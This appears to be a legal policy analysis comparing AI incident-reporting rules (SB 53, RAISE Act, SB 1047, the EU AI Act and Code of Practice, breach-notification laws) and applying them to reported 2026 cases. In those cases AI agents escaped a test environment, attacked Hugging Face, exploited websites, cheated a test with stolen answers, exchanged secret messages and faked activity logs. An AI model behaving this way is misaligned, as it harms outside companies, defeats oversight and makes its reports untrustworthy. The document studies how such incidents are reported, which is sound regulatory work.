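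A principle in the background of SB 53 supports this argument. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Newsom appointed experts to advise on regulating frontier models, and they recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies. A stolen customer list adds no such danger just because an AI company held it. The principle is a weaker reason for leaving out thefts of model weights, since a stolen frontier model might add such danger.

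Eighty short reports from one company would hardly overwhelm a state agency, though there could also be many reports of losses of control, since OpenAI alone has admitted to at least 80. The fear of too many reports is a better argument against reporting every security breach than against reporting every theft of weights or serious loss of control.

Reporting also has drawbacks for developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations described several in a joint letter, which the Assembly committee quoted in its September analysis. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was an excessive fine for what might be a paperwork error, and that developers should have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk assessments developers must send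 to the state. An incident report could be just as useful to an attacker if it described a weakness the developer had not yet fixed.

The harm condition was already in the bill when the associations wrote this letter, so they were not arguing for it. But most of the costs they describe would grow with the number of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena think the costs are small, since the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They call the current threshold exceptionally high for such a basic requirement. The form is easy to fill in, but a developer must first investigate the event and get legal advice on whether it qualifies. A wider trigger would make developers do this more often.

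A harm test should at least make that decision simpler. The developer can usually establish as a fact whether someone has been injured, instead of having to form an opinion about how serious a strange login is. It also has less reason to fear that an official will later disagree with its judgement.

The test in SB 53 is less clear than this suggests. A developer must trace an injury to a theft or a loss of control, and the law does not define "loss of control". The deception category requires no injury and depends almost entirely on judgement.

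Supporters can also point out that the state has sources of information other than incident reports. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing such risks if they tell the Attorney General about certain dangers. Anthropic supported SB 53 as a whole and told the committee that the bill would legally require practices that many developers already followed.

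On this view, other parts of the law provide early warning, and incident reports are for cases where that warning has failed. But the assessment summaries are a poor substitute for reports of particular events. They cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, and they need not mention a break-in.

### The Hugging Face attack under the definition

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena compared the attack on Hugging Face with the definition the three states share. They found it "far from clear" that the law required a report. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that none of those three applied.

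The attack meets neither condition of the weights category, because nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents reached the weights of a frontier model or that the attack injured anyone.

The attack comes closer to the category for catastrophic risks that have come true. It matches two of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control. But Hugging Face's clean-up cost far less than $1 billion, and the attack caused no known injuries.

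The absence of injury also makes it hard to apply the loss-of-control category. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words, but the law requires a report only if that loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

The deception category does not require harm, so whether this attack must be reported depends on that category. A developer has to report only if every element of the category is present, and for this attack each element is in some doubt.

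One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, because they tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting past its restrictions. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, without deceiving anyone. In July, no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

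Later evidence makes deception more likely. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a research group, published an investigation of the attack. Mission Local reported that they found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to see what their models are doing. Falsifying them is much closer to deception than merely breaking a rule, although whether a model can intend to deceive is still debatable.

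The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well the agents could hack in a controlled environment, but not, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, to find out whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, developers would never have to report deception during testing, when they are most likely to find it.

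Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They accepted that a model able to carry out cyberattacks on its own could do more damage, but noted that most improvements in AI increase what a model could do. The attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and they saw only a distant connection between the attack and an event that might kill more than 50 people.

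It is also reasonable to argue that the attack increased catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as possible causes of catastrophe. The attack showed that OpenAI's models could do both against real targets, and that OpenAI might not notice for days. This element concerns increased risk, so the small amount of damage does not settle the question. But the law provides no baseline for measuring the increase, and a developer could take either position in good faith.

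As LawAI noted, it is also unclear whether the main model involved was above the law's computing threshold.

The state took a firmer position than Arnold and Llerena. At an August 10 hearing on the attack, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His agency receives the reports, so its interpretation will influence developers. But that interpretation is not a court ruling, and Snow gave it more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. The faked logs might have changed the agency's answer on deception, though not necessarily on catastrophic risk.

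The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. Hugging Face's clean-up costs could have counted as financial or property damage from a loss of control. The faked logs could have counted as deception, and OpenAI would not have needed to decide whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

The definition gives a clearer answer for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had no apparent duty to report under any of the four categories. The forum members had no known access to the model's weights, and there is no known injury or large-scale damage. Anthropic may have lost control over who was using the model, but no known harm resulted. People got past Anthropic's restrictions, and there is no sign that the model deceived the company. The answer would have been the same if the group had copied the weights, unless that had harmed someone.

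The July draft might not have changed this result, because it too referred to access to weights, and sending requests to a model is a different kind of access.

### Reports of what everyone already knows

Arnold and Llerena object to the harm test mainly because it gives governments too little information. They write that if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, the law provides no information "beyond what the government and public will already know". A government would learn of an incident that killed more than 50 people without a developer's report.

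The objection is less persuasive for smaller harms. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital delays an operation and injures a patient. The hospital will know about the attack, but it may not know that the attackers used a stolen AI model. The developer could report this, but it would first have to discover the connection itself, and the report would come too late to help the patient.

A late report also defeats part of the law's stated purpose. The Assembly committee wrote that reporting should help people identify and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". New York's legislators included a similar aim in the RAISE Act, to inform public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Only the deception category clearly provides for a report before anyone is hurt, and it did not produce one after the Hugging Face attack.

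Arnold and Llerena also see a circular problem in the deception category. A developer often cannot tell whether a model has deceived it, or whether the danger has grown, without a thorough investigation. Reports are meant to bring such information to light, but the duty to report depends on already having it. The problem is worse because the developer makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that the event does not, the state may never get the chance to disagree.

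At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The harm test contributes to this uncertainty because, when no reports arrive, officials can't easily tell whether no qualifying incidents occurred or developers failed to report them.

Newsom's office has answered criticism of SB 53 by saying that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is a fair reply to the charge that California settled the question too early, since legislators had few real cases to learn from in 2025. But the law's updating process does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Each year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it can only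 advise.

New York gave its regulator more freedom. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act and can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether the office could require reports of events outside the four categories. The Act refers broadly to information that would help "safety and transparency", but a developer could argue that a rule should not override the legislature's definition. The office must also include any recommended changes to the Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

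State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also called on California to strengthen SB 53. In November, state agencies recommended wider incident reporting, which would need new legislation because the Office of Emergency Services has no broad power to make rules under SB 53.

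## The view that a serious breach counts in itself

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must tell the AI Office within five days of discovering that someone has stolen its model's weights, even if the thief has not yet used the model. In California, the same developer would not have to report the theft until it had injured or killed someone or contributed to a catastrophe.

The five-day rule reflects the view that a government should hear about a serious breach because of what might follow from it. Legislators in California and New York passed bills based on a similar view before both states adopted the harm test. The European rule applies only to "serious" breaches, and the American bills applied only to those that increased the risk of a disaster.

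### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act imposes the duty to report on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

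Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. In the wording that another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), quotes, it is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
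- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are consequences, so the Act on its own uses a harm test, as California does. The European test is easier to meet in some respects, because it sets no $1 billion threshold for property damage and expressly includes indirect effects. But the list does not include theft of a model's weights.

The Code of Practice brings it in. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, gives the deadlines for a provider's first report. They depend on what the model's involvement led to:

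- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks";
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and it is enough for the provider to suspect that involvement is reasonably likely. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an intrusion may still be under way and a prompt warning could limit the damage.

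The Code defines exfiltration to include access to the weights as well as their transfer out of secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. A spy who opens the files without copying them could therefore trigger the duty. The case of the forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is less clear, because they had no known access to its weights. Their use of the model might still have been a serious cybersecurity breach, since exfiltration and cyberattacks are only examples of such breaches.

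The provider must report far more than California requires. The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It must also describe the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed and what inputs the model received.

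The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Act legal pointed out that the template has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so providers may be less reluctant to file one.

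### Whether the Code widens the law

The deadlines for infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm closely match the Act's list. The five-day deadline matches nothing on that list, so the Code either adds a new kind of serious incident or clarifies what the existing kinds include.

The Act's wording is broad enough to support the second reading for many breaches. An intruder who wrecks a company's servers arguably does serious harm to property. One who copies personal data may cause an infringement of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If these breaches were already serious incidents under the Act, the Code only gives them an earlier deadline.

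A quiet theft of weights is harder to fit into the definition. The developer still has its own copy, the files may contain no personal data, and the thief may not have used the model. A lawyer could call the loss of a valuable trade secret serious harm to property, but that argument would apply equally to a harmless model that had cost a lot to train. It doesn't account for the danger that makes the theft of a frontier model a safety concern.

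The two texts also describe the cause of an incident differently. The Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, while the Code refers to the involvement of a model. A spy with a stolen password can copy a set of weights without any AI system malfunctioning.

The Code's own glossary gives the Act's definition of a term precedence over any competing interpretation, and a voluntary code could not amend an EU regulation anyway. The better reading is therefore that the Code goes beyond the Act for thefts that have not yet harmed anyone, and that developers accept this further commitment when they sign. The European Commission could still disagree. Its only detailed guidance on serious incidents, the draft *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not settle the question because it is about high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports on general-purpose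 models.

A provider that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55. The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A non-signatory must report serious incidents without undue delay, but it can set its own procedure and argue that a theft without consequences falls outside Article 3(49). The Commission could reply that a procedure much weaker than the Code's is not adequate.

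### The bills in California and New York

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of these ways:

- a model autonomously does something other than what a user requested;
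- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or the developer releases them by accident;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Critical harm meant, broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. The developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had happened. Newsom's main objection to the bill was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

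New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, had a very similar list. It included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", and any unauthorised use of a frontier model, without SB 1047's condition that the use cause or enable critical harm. But an event on the list counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm here meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The deadline was again 72 hours.

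Under both bills, whether a theft of weights was reportable depended partly on a judgement about what the model could do. If someone stole a model that the developer's own tests had shown could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could hardly deny that the risk had increased. But if the stolen model was weaker than others that anyone could download for free, the theft would have changed little. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closer to a pure breach test, because it covered any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights.

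Hochul asked for the changes that narrowed New York's law. In 2026 legislators replaced the original version's list of incidents with California's four categories and their harm test. The law no longer lists unauthorised use of a model or the failure of a developer's controls, though such a failure still counts if it comes within another category, such as a loss of control that hurts someone. Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard.

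Hochul's complaint that the original lacked specificity has some merit, because a developer could reasonably wonder which failures were "critical" or what evidence was "demonstrable". But the new text's deception category depends on whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is no easier to measure.

The narrowing would matter in a case like Mythos Preview. The forum members plainly used the model without authorisation, so under the original Act the remaining question would have been whether their access increased the risk of critical harm. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking skill, which suggests that access by strangers carried some risk, though the group reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity.

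| Text | Theft of weights, no known harm | A model breaks into a company, no injuries | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act alone | Doubtful | If it causes serious harm to property or another listed outcome | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Yes | If the breach is "serious" | Five days |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Same condition | 72 hours |
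| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | If it gives demonstrable evidence of such a risk | Same condition | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it causes a catastrophe or meets the deception test | 15 days |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | No | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

### SB 1047 and the attack on Hugging Face

Senator Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face is plausible, but the bill's wording does not settle it. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so they were arguably doing something other than what a user had requested. OpenAI could have answered that they were carrying out a requested hacking test by forbidden means. The failure of controls supports Wiener's claim better, since the agents got out of a closed test environment and ran code on another company's servers. SB 1047 did not require that anyone be hurt or that the agents deceive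 OpenAI.

OpenAI's best argument would have been that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. Arnold and Llerena had a similar doubt about SB 53. SB 1047 set a slightly lower bar, because its damage threshold was $500 million rather than $1 billion and the increase in risk did not have to be material. The attack would probably have met that bar, since unsupervised agents attacked real servers and OpenAI did not recognise the attack as its own for a week. SB 1047 might still not have covered the internal model, because it applied only to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

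Under SB 1047, the state might not have learned of the attack on Hugging Face much sooner than the public did. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so it would have had until July 23 to report the attack, two days after it announced it. A report on an earlier event could have made more difference. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal OpenAI service. If that was a critical failure of controls that raised the risk of disaster, a report would have been due by July 8, before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, which suggests that it did not see the event as that serious, and the bill would have left the first judgement to the developer.

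### The case for reporting early

A breach is usually easier to establish than its consequences. A developer controls the computers that hold its weights, and its access records may show that someone copied the files. It has no similar records of what the thief does next. To apply a rule based on injury, the developer must trace events on other people's computers, perhaps months later. It can apply a rule based on the breach by examining its own computers.

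A government cannot recall stolen weights, but early notice also gives it time to look for the thief, warn likely targets and advise other developers with the same weakness. According to the Code, another reason to start early is that evidence about the run-up to an incident may be scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the provider understands what has happened.

In mid-July, for example, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence in the Hugging Face case. An authority with early reports from both companies might have suggested a connection before July 20. The authority might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI did, because reports are useful only if someone with enough technical knowledge compares them.

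Early reports contain more mistakes, and writing them takes people away from containing the breach. The Code partly addresses this by asking providers to report only what they know and note what is missing. Providers can also combine similar incidents into one report if they occur within the reporting period. These rules would help a developer report dozens of escapes, but would not help it decide which of them were serious.

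A breach trigger would also miss some thefts that matter. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 took details of its technology, not model weights. The American bills covered the theft of weights, and the Code requires that a model be involved in some way. A foreign government might learn more from a developer's research plans than from the weights of last year's model, but the developer would probably not have to report the theft of those plans under any of these texts.

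The duty also depends on the developer noticing the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that none of the monitoring in place caught OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and that outside researchers found them. To reduce this weakness, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. The reporting period may still start late, because it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, not from when a careful provider would have.

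### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act may not cover the models most likely to escape from a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released.

Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank cep, concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty. He relied on Article 2(8) and on his reading that Article 55 binds providers only for models they have placed on the market. He called the gap structural because developers carry out their most demanding tests before releasing a model. He noted that aviation has avoided the same gap because independent accident investigators look into test flights as well as flights by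 certified aircraft.

There are at least two arguments that the duty applied. One is that a released model also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This is a good argument for the Hugging Face case, but it depends on which models a developer happened to include in a test, and it would have failed if OpenAI had used only unreleased ones. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concluded that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

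The other argument is that a test loses its exemption once the model escapes. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it was unclear how the provision would apply to a model that escapes and affects real systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, a Commission official took the view that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The experts mentioned in the article disagreed.

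The official's position makes sense as policy, since the exemption is meant for work that stays in the laboratory, but the text of the Act supports it less clearly. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well. A court could still decide that an attack on an outside company is not a "testing activity" at all.

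The Code applies to a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release, so a signatory such as OpenAI has promised to report incidents that Article 55 may not cover. But the Code is a means of complying with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to an unreleased model, the Commission may have no legal power to enforce that promise. Küsters suggested that the Commission use the Code or new guidance to explain how providers should report incidents from pre-release tests.

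### How serious a breach has to be

The Code names two kinds of serious cybersecurity breach but does not say how severe a breach must be to count as serious. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers is serious, but an agent's guessing the password to an abandoned website may not be. DLA Piper wrote that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this.

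Failed attacks have no reporting deadline of their own. The Code defines a near miss as an event in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it calls for data on near misses only in the final report on an actual incident. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project but failed, so probably no report was due under the five-day rule.

OpenAI's dealings with the AI Office suggest that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, though the evidence is contradictory. When asked about the German wiki on September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and other outlets took this to be a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated on September 18 that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the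 wiki.

Regnier's words could support either account. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the Commission was aware of the wiki incident and had received "an incident report" ("un informe de incidencia"), but that sentence doesn't specify what the report was about. It may have been the earlier report on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may never have filed a formal report on the wiki.

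If OpenAI did file a report, the legal basis is unknown. According to Swissinfo, the researchers who studied the wiki found that some agents had tried to exploit the site's security flaws, so OpenAI might have treated the episode as a cyberattack, which has a five-day deadline. It might instead have relied on the 15-day deadline for serious harm to property, but The Next Web noted that nobody had shown any measurable harm.

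Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. The agents used the site from May 11 to July 2, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI's leaders knew about the activity weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5. If the five-day rule applied, a report filed in September would probably have been late.

Another case supports the idea that OpenAI sets a high bar. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might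 be reading "serious incident" restrictively. If OpenAI's account is right, however, there may have been nothing serious to report.

### The Commission's response

The Commission did get early notice of the best-known cases. On July 31, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That means OpenAI told them about the Hugging Face incident by July 21, one day after it learned that its agents were responsible and well within the five-day deadline. However, the officials described informal contact and expected more information to follow.

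Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web noted that the Commission can impose these fines for incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. On September 11 he added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

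The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the Euronews report without verifying it independently.

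The Commission can use these requests to learn about a breach that a provider has chosen not to report. But it has to know enough to ask, and a provider could object that Article 2(8) prevents the Commission from demanding an answer. By mid-October the Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the Act, or published a ruling on whether the Act covers an escaped test model. MLex reported in September that some lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing whether to amend the law.

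## The view that existing breach-notification law is enough

Many laws already require companies to report cybersecurity breaches. On this view, an AI developer should give the same notices after a breach as a bank or a hospital would, and should not have to file a separate safety report.

How well existing breach-notification law works depends on what each law protects. The hardest case is a theft of model weights but no personal data. Laws that protect personal data do not apply to it. Laws that protect investors, critical infrastructure or essential services might, but they cover only some developers, and the broadest American one is not yet in force.

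### A default with few open defenders

No prominent critic of the AI safety laws seems to have defended this view in full. The closest statement is in R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), in which a group of associations opposed New York's bill and favored industry best practices, safety research and "enforcing existing laws against harmful misuse of technology". But laws against misuse punish criminals who use a model, without requiring the developer to tell anyone that it was stolen.

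Other critics objected to the new duties without showing that the old ones were enough. The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, complained that the RAISE Act would create "a reporting and compliance bureaucracy" and distract developers from their existing work on risk, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In August 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to SB 53's "vague and unworkable safety incident reporting obligations", which legislators narrowed the following month.

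The view matters mainly because it describes what happens by default. When a breach falls outside SB 53's harm test, any duty to report it must come from another law.

### Laws that protect personal data

All 50 US states have breach-notification laws. California's, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, applies to anyone who does business in the state and owns or licenses computerised data that includes personal information. They must notify a resident when an unauthorised person acquires that resident's unencrypted personal information, or when they reasonably believe that one has. Personal information means either a name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or medical details, or the login to an online account.

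DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary of the state's breach-notification statute, lists no harm threshold, so California requires notice when a thief copies a resident's name and Social Security number, even if the thief does nothing with them. The state does not require notice of the theft of a frontier model that the thief never uses.

Since January 1, 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). The law previously set no fixed number of days. A business may still delay notice if the police need it to, or if it needs time to work out how far the breach extends. A business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a copy of the notice to the Attorney General within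 15 days of notifying them, as LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025) explains. The Attorney General may therefore not learn of a large breach until 45 days after the business discovers it, or later if a delay is permitted.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more kinds of data, because any information about an identifiable person counts, including a name or a work email address. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must tell its national data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must describe the data and the number of people involved, the likely consequences and its response, but can send these details in stages. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk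 to them is high.

Neither law covers the theft of weights as such. Weights are not on California's list, and the GDPR protects information about people, not commercial secrets. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The developer might therefore have to report a personal-data breach under the GDPR if a thief could extract personal details that the model had memorised from its training data. But whether the authority heard of the theft would then depend on what the model had memorised, and a model with dangerous abilities might have memorised very little about anyone.

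The EU may soon require fewer reports under Article 33. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold for notifying the authority to match the one for notifying the people affected. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position keeps the Commission's higher threshold, a likely high risk to people, and extends the deadline to 96 hours. The Council and the European Parliament must still agree on a final text, so the 72-hour rule remains in force.

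### What a developer owes its investors

In the United States, companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of which have publicly traded shares, must disclose serious security incidents to investors. This requirement took effect in December 2023 and is in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events.

An incident is reportable if it is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than of discovering the break-in, but it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The filing is public, though the US Attorney General can postpone publication if it would seriously endanger national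 security or public safety.

Item 1.05 could cover a theft of model weights, because it applies to any information on a company's systems. If a listed developer lost the weights of its best model, it might well expect to lose business to whoever obtained them. But materiality measures importance to investors. A company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, could reasonably decide that the theft of one older model would not affect its finances, even if that model could help someone make a weapon.

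Austin points out in *Whose data breach is it anyway?* that the SEC's incident rule applies only to companies that report under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A private company therefore has no duty to file Form 8-K unless it reports to the SEC for another reason, such as having publicly traded debt. A private developer may still owe its investors information under a contract, and US rules against securities fraud apply to private sales of shares. If a developer raised money by falsely assuring investors that nobody had stolen its models, the investors could sue. But they would first have to find out about the theft, and those rules don't require the developer to tell the public.

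In April 2026 the American Bankers Association and four other associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). They want to return to the older approach, in which companies disclose material incidents under general principles. They were responding to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who in January had invited comments on the agency's disclosure rules with the aim of avoiding "the disclosure of immaterial information" (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The SEC does not appear to have changed the item since.

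### Whether AI developers are critical infrastructure

The American law most likely to cover a theft of model weights is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It would require organisations in critical sectors to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

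None of this applies until CISA issues its final rule. The agency missed the statutory deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA also missed a September target before sending the rule to the White House on October 1, and that the White House was still reviewing it on November 11. The text of the final rule is not public, so its coverage is uncertain.

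Under the CIRCIA rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a theft of model weights would probably be reportable. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the incident must be one that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The incident must also be substantial, but a substantial loss of confidentiality can be enough, even if the developer's products keep working and nobody is hurt.

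The proposal would also cover most frontier developers. It applies to organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, that are too large to count as small businesses under federal standards. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue far exceeds the revenue limits in those standards. A start-up with a capable model but few staff and little income might count as a small business.

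CISA could still narrow this coverage. Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, estimated that the proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters thought this was too many. In February 2026 the agency asked for views on changing or removing the size test, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Without that test, a developer would have to report only if it met one of the proposal's criteria for particular sectors. One criterion is supplying information technology to the federal government, so a developer with federal customers might still be covered. Fein, Skeath and Leslie took the agency's June meetings with industry as a sign that it might revise important parts of the proposal (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

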